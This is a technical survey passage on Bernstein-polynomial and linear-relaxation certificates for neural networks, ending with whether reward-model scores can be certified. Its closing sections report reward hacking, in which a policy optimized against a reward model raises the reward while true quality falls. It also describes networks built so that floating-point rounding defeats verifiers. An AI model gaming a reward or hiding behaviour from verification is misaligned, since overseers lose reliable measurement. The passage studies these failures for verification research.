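The two lines are parallel at every neuron, so the final upper and lower bounds are parallel too. The gap between them is a sum with one term per neuron. BernBRS uses these terms to decide whether to split the interval of an input or the intervals of certain neurons.

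For networks with many inputs, the tool often restricts several neurons at once to the middle of their intervals. With 784 inputs and random Gaussian weights, a first-layer neuron's pre-activation falls within about a tenth of its interval for nearly all points in the box. Restricting p neurons this way produces at most 2p + 1 pieces, instead of the 3ᵖ from separate three-way splits. The tool puts almost all the volume in one piece and only about 0.003% in each of the others. But a certificate for the whole box must cover these small pieces too, and an attacker can choose an input from one of them.

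### How much of the input set BernBRS certifies

Albool and Shoukry tested BernBRS on classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Each run used a box around one test image. They chose the outputs whose margin for the image's label was above the median over the box, so about half the box belonged to the true set. The 108 runs covered 30 networks in 36 combinations of network and box size, with three images for each combination.

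The inner ratio is the volume of the inner set divided by that of the true set, so 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over three images. Method 1 forces every activation function to be increasing and limits how much each layer between hidden layers can distort distances. Method 2 trains on certified bounds, as in the 2023 work.

| Data set, training method | Width 100 | Width 300 | Width 500 | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
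|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| MNIST, 2 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| GTSRB, 1 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| GTSRB, 2 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

The width columns are for four hidden layers and pixel changes of up to 8/255. The layer columns are for width 100 and changes of up to 0.02.

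The ratio generally falls as networks get wider or deeper. With method 2, training also contributes to the fall, because Albool and Shoukry trained the wider networks to withstand smaller changes, reducing the target from 0.01 at width 100 to 0.001 at width 500 on MNIST. With method 1, every activation function is increasing, so its enclosure is exact on any interval within [−5, 5]. The losses with this method must come from how the network combines its neurons and from the limited number of splits.

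The baseline used CROWN's linear bounds and split only the input box. Given about the same time, it certified no inputs in any of the 108 runs and ruled none out in 105 of them. Splitting one pixel out of hundreds changes the bounds very little, so this was a weak baseline for image classifiers. Existing backward tools that also split neurons support only ReLU networks, and Albool and Shoukry did not test them.

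### A robot that falls in a linearized simulator

In another experiment, BernBRS searched for states from which a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, would fall over. The robot's state consists of 17 numbers, and a Bernstein network with 128 hidden neurons outputs six motor actions. The robot fell in 8 of 50 test runs, and Albool and Shoukry analysed five of these falls.

The simulator is not a neural network, so they replaced each of its steps with a linear function fitted around a recorded path. Each combined step of controller and robot then forms two layers of a larger Bernstein network, so twenty steps, or one second, make 40 layers. Extra neurons carry the state from layer to layer. Their coefficients represent the identity function exactly, so they don't loosen the bounds.

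For each fall, BernBRS ran on two boxes of starting states at each of twenty starting times, for 200 runs in all. Each run searched for the states from which the robot tips forward by at least one radian. None of the 20,000 states sampled from each box contradicted the certificates.

The certificates hold for the linearized model, not the simulator, as Albool and Shoukry state. They replayed certified states in the original simulator, but this was only a test. A robot's feet repeatedly hit and leave the ground, which a linear function cannot represent well. At some sampled points, values in the linearized model reached a million, far beyond anything the robot could do. The same limit applies to their certificates for the TinyBERT student.

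### Screening control software

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) applies DeepBern-Nets to conventional control programs. It searches for sequences of program branches that lead a machine into a dangerous state, such as an overflowing tank. One Bernstein network predicts the machine's next state, and another computes a safety score that is positive when the machine meets its requirement. If the lower bound on the score is positive for a whole group of sequences, RampoNN discards the group. It passes the undecided ones to a slower search for actual failures.

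The safety score uses minimums and maximums, which are not polynomials. Tsujio and colleagues write them in terms of |x| and replace |x| with its Bernstein approximation, so they must again add a bound on the approximation error. At degree 4, if the two numbers being compared differ by at most 1, the approximate minimum can be off by 3/16. The Bernstein approximation of |x| is never below |x|, so the approximate minimum never exceeds the true one. For a requirement built only from minimums, such as keeping the water level below a limit at all times, a positive lower bound on the approximate score therefore proves that the true score is positive for the modelled states, without the error bound. The approximate maximum is never below the true one, so a requirement that allows alternatives still needs the error bound.

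The Bernstein models of the machines had much tighter bounds than ReLU models analysed with α-CROWN. For the water tank, with three layers of 128 neurons, the enclosure exceeded the sampled range by 88% with Bernstein activations and by 324% with ReLU. For a car engine, the largest Bernstein network's enclosure was about 20 times the sampled volume, while the comparable ReLU enclosure was about 18,700 times the sampled volume. The paper's text gives the Bernstein excess as only 19.0082%, but its table gives 1,900.82%, which matches the listed volumes.

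The two most accurate Bernstein models of the engine had the loosest enclosures. Their prediction error was 0.0014, compared with around 0.24 for the other Bernstein models.

RampoNN found more failures than the other tools and was the only one to find the engine failures that took ten steps to develop. Its proofs depend on an assumed limit on how much the trained model differs from the real machine. *Bern2Edge* (2026) also uses Bernstein networks, but as compressed versions of larger networks for small devices.

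### Networks that are already polynomials

Polynomial networks, also called Π-nets, have no separate activation functions. The first layer computes k linear functions of the input. Each later layer multiplies each of these k numbers by the sum of 1 and another linear function of the input, and the outputs are weighted sums of the final numbers. After N layers, each output is a polynomial of total degree at most N. In principle, one could compute its Bernstein coefficients and read off the bounds.

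The difficulty is the number of inputs. A network of degree 2 with k = 16 classifies MNIST digits with 25,258 parameters, but each output can have 3⁷⁸⁴ Bernstein coefficients, or about 10³⁷⁴. The network stays small because it stores the polynomial as sums of products. Multiplying out the products gives up to 308,505 ordinary terms per output at degree 2 and about 16 billion at degree 4. Smith's implicit Bernstein form depends on having few terms that combine several inputs, so it is unlikely to help.

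A faster way to find only the extreme coefficients is unlikely to exist either, because finding the largest one is NP-hard even for networks of degree 2. The cut polynomial, whose largest Bernstein coefficient equals the size of the largest cut, can be written as a small network of this kind. The network has one hidden number, xᵢ(1 − 2xⱼ), for each edge between i and j, and one more for the remaining linear terms. The sum of all the hidden numbers is the cut polynomial.

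Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, use a different bound. Their verifier, VPN, adds to the polynomial g a term that is never positive on the box:

g(x) + α · [(x₁ − l₁)(x₁ − u₁) + … + (x_d − l_d)(x_d − u_d)].

If α is large enough, the result is convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum, which is a lower bound for g. The added term is at least −α/4 times the sum of the squared side lengths, so its effect shrinks with the square of the box's size, like the error of the Bernstein enclosure.

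For example, the triangle's cut polynomial has a maximum of 2. To bound the maximum, we minimise the negative of the polynomial. With S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and the smallest sufficient value, α = 1, the convex function is S² − 3S. Its minimum is −9/4, which gives an upper bound of 2.25. VPN's simpler rule sets α to half the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. Here α is then 2, which loosens the bound to 3, the same as the linear program gave earlier.

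VPN does not need to store that matrix, which would have 764 million entries for the largest images tested. It estimates the largest eigenvalue by repeated multiplication, which approaches the true value from below, while gradient descent approaches the minimum from above. Stopping either method too early could make the stated lower bound slightly too high, so a strict proof also has to bound these numerical errors.

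Abad Rocamora and colleagues combined the bound with a branch-and-bound search and tested it on up to 1,000 images per data set. Plain interval propagation again verified none of the images.

| Data set | Degree | Clean accuracy (%) | ε | Verified by VPN (%) | Upper limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 98.6 | 0.015 | 96.3 | 96.4 |
| MNIST | 4 | 98.6 | 0.026 | 92.9 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 63.5 | 1/255 | 44.4 | 44.6 |
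| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 63.5 | 2/255 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 62.6 | 1/255 | 45.5 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 62.6 | 2/255 | 16.5 | 30.5 |

VPN comes closer to the upper limits than Bern-IBP did in most of its tests, but it searches over many smaller boxes, while Bern-IBP makes a single pass. In the last row, the search runs out of time as the degree and the box grow. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that VPN does not scale to high-degree polynomial networks, which include the best-performing ones.

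## Can the score of a reward model be certified this way?

Nobody appears to have published a Bernstein certificate for the score of a reward model. In the closest study, Albool and Shoukry certify a student network that replaces part of TinyBERT, a small language model.

Reward models do have other kinds of guarantees. *VeriBound* (2026) gives statistical bounds on the average error of process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. These bounds loosen as the test tasks become less like the training tasks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) certifies how far the weights of a reward model's last layer can move, with the text held fixed, before an answer's score crosses its group's average. Neither result bounds the score over a set of texts.

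### A bound that needs no polynomials

Most reward models are transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and output a single number. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information between tokens and a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. A last linear layer turns one of the final vectors into the score.

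For many of these models, a short calculation bounds the score over all texts. Models built on Meta's Llama normalize the final vector just before the last layer. They divide it by the root mean square of its d entries, which leaves a vector of length at most √d, and then multiply each entry by a learned weight. Let v be the entrywise product of these weights and the last layer's weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score lies between −√d‖v‖ and √d‖v‖, with both bounds shifted by the last layer's constant term if it has one.

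This bound holds in exact arithmetic for every text of every length, whatever the blocks compute, but it is loose. Llama 3 8B has d = 4,096, so if v has length 1, the enclosure is [−64, 64], while a final vector pointing in a random direction would typically score around 1 or −1. A certificate is worth computing only if it gives a much narrower range on some smaller set of texts.

### From a text to a box

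Tokens are discrete, so there are no values between "good" and "great" to form an interval. A verifier can instead draw a box around the vector of one or more tokens. The box may contain the vectors of other words, but almost none of its points correspond to a word.

TinyBERT represents each word as a vector with 312 entries. Even for a single word, a polynomial of degree 1 in each entry has 2³¹² Bernstein coefficients, or about 8 × 10⁹³. That is too many to compute, so the whole model can't be expanded at once, which leaves the methods that work layer by layer.

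Attention is harder for these methods than an ordinary layer. For each pair of tokens, it computes the dot product of a "query" vector from one and a "key" vector from the other. A function called softmax turns these numbers into weights by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The layer's output for a token is the weighted average of "value" vectors from all the tokens.

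The Bernstein enclosure of a single product xy is exact, because the product has degree 1 in each input. Products of queries and keys are harder to bound because both often depend on the same words, which causes the dependency problem.

Softmax is not a polynomial, but like the Bernstein basis, its weights are positive and add up to one. Every entry of the attention output therefore lies between the smallest and largest matching entries of the value vectors. A polynomial approximation of softmax generally loses this guarantee. If the final normalization is replaced by a polynomial, the one-line bound above no longer holds either.

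The degrees also multiply quickly. Suppose a polynomial of degree 9 replaces softmax, acting on each dot product separately, and another of degree 9 replaces the activation in the feed-forward network. The dot products then have total degree 2 in the block's input, the attention weights have degree 18, the weighted values have degree 19, and the block's output has degree 171. After four blocks the degree can reach 171⁴, about 855 million, even without a polynomial for the normalization.

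### What encrypted computation shows about input ranges

Cryptographers have built polynomial transformers for use with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted text without being able to read it. CKKS, the usual scheme for neural networks, offers only addition, multiplication and a way to shift positions, so every other function needs a polynomial substitute. Each substitute is accurate only on a limited interval, which has to be known in advance. *Fast and Accurate Homomorphic Softmax Evaluation* (2024) says this can be "quite a formidable task".

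Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues (2023) built the first polynomial transformer in *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption*. They found softmax too hard to approximate directly, so they applied an activation to each dot product instead. Without softmax's averaging, the weights exploded early in training. Scaling the result down according to the length of the text fixed this.

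Normalization caused more trouble because it requires computing one over the square root of a variance, which ranged from 1 to 10⁹ in Zimerman and colleagues' trained models. They added a training phase that penalizes large values. In the model they plot, this cut the largest variance from 3,300 to 300 and the range of the activations' inputs from 70 to 20. The conversion raised a 12-layer model's perplexity from 16.89 to 18.91, meaning it became somewhat worse at predicting text. The final step, substituting the polynomials, accounted for 1.76 of that increase.

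Ranges can also drift. In *HETAL* (2024), the largest input to softmax varied from 0.38 to over 100 while a classifier trained on MNIST.

By 2026 researchers had applied the method to full-sized language models. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B on an encrypted input of 128 tokens in 366 seconds on one GPU. They recorded the smallest and largest input to each function on sample texts and multiplied both by 1.2, noting that this does not guarantee that every input falls within the resulting range. *ROSETTA* (2026) also measures its ranges for Llama 3 8B on data.

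The permitted error matters as much as the range. For SiLU, the activation in Llama's feed-forward networks, Fan and colleagues needed an average degree of 64 per layer for an error of about 0.00024. Allowing an error of about 0.02 reduced the average degree to 23. They chose the larger error by adding random noise to the model and checking that its perplexity hardly changed. This test is sensible for an encrypted chatbot, but a certificate must account for the worst case.

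A polynomial approximation quickly becomes inaccurate outside its interval. The quadratic (x² + x + 1/8)/2 is within 1/16 of ReLU on [−1, 1], but at x = 10 it equals about 55, while ReLU equals 10. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino et al., 2026) shows that this is a practical weakness. Its search algorithm looks for slightly altered inputs that leave the sampled ranges, and it ruined a CIFAR-10 network's outputs for about 47% of the ordinary images tested.

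The remedy is to prove the range of every neuron before choosing the polynomials, and to bound provably how far the polynomial network's output can differ from the original's. A Bernstein certificate needs these proofs too. So far the method covers fully connected and convolutional layers. A transformer would also need proven ranges for softmax and normalization.

### How far linear relaxation has got

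Linear relaxation does not require a polynomial version of the model. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first such verifier for transformers with attention layers. Its main new ingredient is a flat bound on the product of two varying numbers. If x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d], then (x − a)(d − y) is at least 0, and multiplying out gives

xy ≤ dx + ay − ad.

Expanding (b − x)(y − c) ≥ 0 gives a second bound, xy ≤ cx + by − bc. When x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the two upper bounds are x − y + 1 and y − x + 1. At x = 1, y = −1, the first equals 3 and the second equals −1, which is the exact product. At x = −1, y = 1, the first is exact and the second equals 3.

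The 2020 verifier always uses the first bound. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine the two bounds in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. They write the smaller of two numbers A and B as A − ReLU(A − B) and apply the known linear bounds for ReLU, which gives a weighted average of the two planes. One version of their tool picks a plane by a simple rule, and a slower version tunes the weights by gradient descent. In the example, equal weights give the constant bound 1, which is the true maximum.

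They tested ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, and searched for the largest change to one word's vector that provably does not change the label. On classifiers with six layers, the tuned version certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the 2020 method did. The table gives the average time per search on SST, a set of film reviews.

| Model | 2020 method (seconds) | Simple rule (seconds) | Tuned weights (seconds) |
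|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT (4 layers) | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

These models are far smaller than a modern reward model, and all except TinyBERT use a normalization that skips the division by the standard deviation. The tests were also easier than verifying a box would be, because they limit the sum of the absolute changes to ε, while a box that lets each of 312 entries move by ε allows a total change of up to 312ε. Liu and colleagues describe the verification of transformers as still "at a very early stage".

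*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) tightens the bounds for softmax and leaves tight bounds for products to future work.

### The TinyBERT student

Albool and Shoukry avoid softmax in the last transformer block by training a student network that replaces that block. The teacher is a four-block TinyBERT trained to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and it labels 88.65% of 872 test sentences correctly. The student keeps the first three blocks unchanged and replaces everything after them with a network whose activations are Bernstein polynomials of degree 9. This network has three attention heads (attention computations that run side by side) instead of the 12 in TinyBERT's last block, and it uses an increasing polynomial instead of softmax. The student labels 88.53% of the test sentences correctly and agrees with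 TinyBERT on 99.2% of them.

For each certificate, they free one word of a sentence and hold everything else fixed. The last block receives this word as a vector of 312 numbers, and nothing else in the student's input varies. They rewrite the student as an ordinary Bernstein network in these numbers:

1. The classifier reads only the vector of a special marker token. That token's query stays fixed, so each dot product is a linear function of the free word's vector.
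2. Each weight then passes through the degree-9 polynomial, which is already in Bernstein form.
3. The product of a weight a and a value b equals ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4. Squares are polynomials in one input, so ordinary Bernstein neurons can compute them.

The rewritten network has 1,395 neurons in four layers. BernBRS, a tool that finds the inputs that lead to chosen outputs, can then analyse this network.

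Albool and Shoukry drew 50 test sentences and kept the 43 that both models label correctly. In each sentence, they let the vector of one content word vary, choosing the word with the highest attention weight from the marker token. The box lets each of the vector's 312 numbers move by up to one standard deviation, measured over the training tokens. They then tried 21,619 vocabulary words in each sentence and kept those whose vectors fell inside the box, which gave 6,321 words across all sentences, or about 147 per sentence.

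BernBRS proved that the student keeps the correct label for 6,320 of the 6,321 words, and left one undecided. When Albool and Shoukry put the words into the sentences and ran TinyBERT itself, it kept the correct label for all 6,321.

No word in any box changed TinyBERT's label, so the test could hardly have failed, and we can't tell from it whether a failure would have shown up in the student's certificates. The boxes also covered only 0.7% of the roughly 930,000 combinations of word and sentence.

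Even for the student, the proof doesn't cover all the effects of replacing a word. It holds the other tokens' vectors constant at the input of the last block, but the first three blocks mix the new word into those tokens, so their vectors change too, including the marker token's.

### Why the certificate stops at the student

The student's bounds are guaranteed to hold for the teacher only after they are widened by ε at each end, where ε is a proven limit on how much the two models' scores differ anywhere in the box.

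The 6,321 agreements do not establish such a limit, because they cover only finitely many points in a 312-dimensional space. The teacher could behave differently between those points, as with the narrow spike that a thousand random tests miss. The agreements also compare only labels. Two models can both label a sentence positive but give it very different scores, and for a reward model the score itself matters.

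Bounding the difference between two networks can be easier than bounding either one if the networks are alike. Subtracting two separate enclosures of width w gives an interval of width 2w, even if the networks are identical and the true difference is zero. *ReluDiff* (2020) avoids this by tracking the difference neuron by neuron from the first layer on. In an example in *NeuroDiff* (2020), this shrinks the bounds on the difference from [−21.83, 21.12] to [−3.11, 2.56].

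The saving is largest when the weights are the same and only the activations differ, as with Kern and colleagues' networks. Suppose one network uses an activation σ and the other uses a polynomial within ε of σ over the proven range. If the inputs to two matching neurons differ by at most e, their outputs differ by at most ε + Le, where L is the Lipschitz constant of σ. In the first hidden layer the inputs are equal, so e is 0. With a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, output weights of at most 0.1 in absolute value and ε = 0.01, the networks' outputs differ by at most 0.1, however widely each varies over the box.

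TinyBERT and its student share their first three blocks, so a proof only needs to compare the layers after them. Those layers have different architectures, and no neuron in the student's matches one in TinyBERT's, so a tool would have to bound TinyBERT's softmax over the box. If it could do that tightly, it could probably bound TinyBERT's output directly, as Liu and colleagues do for a TinyBERT with ReLU activations, and the student would be unnecessary.

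A better candidate would keep the teacher's weights and replace only softmax, normalization and the activations with polynomials, each over a proven input range. The bound on its difference from the teacher could then be built from small errors at matching neurons. In a deep model these errors may still grow, since each layer can multiply the differences it receives.

Alternatively, a developer could use the student as the reward model in place of the teacher, as an engineer can with a retrained controller. This is more realistic for a reward model than for a product that customers already rely on, because the developer alone decides which model supplies the training signal. The student would still have to judge answers well, which only tests can establish.

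### Exact arithmetic and real computers

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the answer can depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double precision, rounding down, this evaluates to 0 from left to right but to 1 if the computer subtracts first. A graphics processor that splits a sum among many units may add the terms in a different order each time.

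*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantees. Szász and colleagues build networks with hidden behaviour that only appears under a particular precision or order of operations. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound these networks as deployed. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because its bounds then apply to an exact version of the network rather than the deployed one.

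Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much this matters for honestly trained models. He attacked a certifier that is formally proved correct for exact arithmetic. He found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers in 32-bit precision, but only for input changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. He found none at the standard sizes of 0.141 to 0.3.

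The results were different when Murray assumed that an attacker controls the weights. He added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but on a computer the large numbers cause rounding errors. The network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 test images at the standard size. For 24 of those, he found a nearby image that the network classified differently. With the same trick, he refuted 7.9% of the certificates for CIFAR-10.

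Murray's solution is to add a proven limit on the gap between exact and rounded outputs over the whole set of inputs. A certified score would need the same allowance in addition to the ε for approximation. His proofs cover dense networks with activations such as ReLU that a computer evaluates without rounding, which excludes softmax. Precision is a further concern for large language models, which usually run with 16-bit numbers. In 16-bit precision, Murray found false certificates for changes of 0.0004 to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in 32-bit.

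### A box of vectors is not a set of rewordings

When only one word is free to vary, running the model on every word in the vocabulary is simpler than any of these methods. For TinyBERT this takes 21,619 runs per sentence, and the result covers every substitution on the real model, including its rounding. Enumeration becomes impractical only when several words vary at once, since two free words give 467 million combinations and three give about 10 trillion.

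A box can cover all such combinations at once. For each position, we list the permitted words and take the smallest box that contains their vectors. Any bound over the product of these boxes holds for every combination. But the boxes contain far more than the vectors of the listed words, so the bound may be loose. The exact rewriting of the TinyBERT student also becomes more complicated, because it relies on only one vector being free.

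A certificate for a box of inputs cannot cover changes in the number of tokens. With 312 numbers per token, a text of 20 tokens is a point in 6,240 dimensions and a text of 21 tokens is a point in 6,552, so no box around the first contains the second. Even a misspelling can change the number of tokens, since the model may split an unfamiliar spelling into more of them.

Real rewordings often change the length, and reward models handle them badly. *reWordBench* (2025) measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, before and after the texts are reworded. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the benchmark's 28 transformations, which include paraphrasing and converting a text to another language or to speech and back. Accuracy fell substantially across models, in many cases below the 50% expected from guessing. Of seven reward models, the classifier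 that was most accurate on the original texts no longer led after 18 of the 28 transformations.

A range certificate could catch some of this. If the better answer provably scores at least a over its box, the worse answer provably scores at most b over its own, and a is larger than b, then no substitution inside the boxes can reverse the ranking. A failed proof would show the developer which pairs to test more closely, although the bounds might just be loose. The certificate would miss paraphrases, back-translations and most other edits that add or remove tokens. *reWordBench* addresses those edits without proofs, by training a reward model to be robust to paraphrases, which also made it more robust to the other transformations.

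### A stable score can still be wrong

In the TinyBERT study, BernBRS proved that the student still labels the sentence "jones does offer a brutal form of charisma" positive if "ruthless" replaces "brutal". That label is probably right, because the two words mean much the same here, but the proof does not establish this. If the box around "loved" in another sentence had contained "hated", a proof that the label stays positive would have certified a mistake.

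The same applies to a high score. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that when a language model optimizes against a fixed reward model, the reward keeps rising while the true quality peaks and then falls. An upper limit on the score would stop the rise at some point, but the quality might have peaked long before then.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* also simulates a milder case, in which a developer picks the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts and the score has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. This choice achieves 50.2% of the gain that a perfect judge's choice would have achieved. Proving the range of the score would not change that figure, because it would not change the correlation.

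*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems, using a second model to judge its answers. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o, a stronger model, judged a sample of 1,000 answers as a reference. The two judgements diverged after about 450 training steps, and the reference score fell steeply towards the end. If the judge's reward was 1 for an answer it judged correct and 0 for one it judged incorrect, as is common for such tasks, a certificate that the reward stays between 0 and 1 would have been true throughout training.
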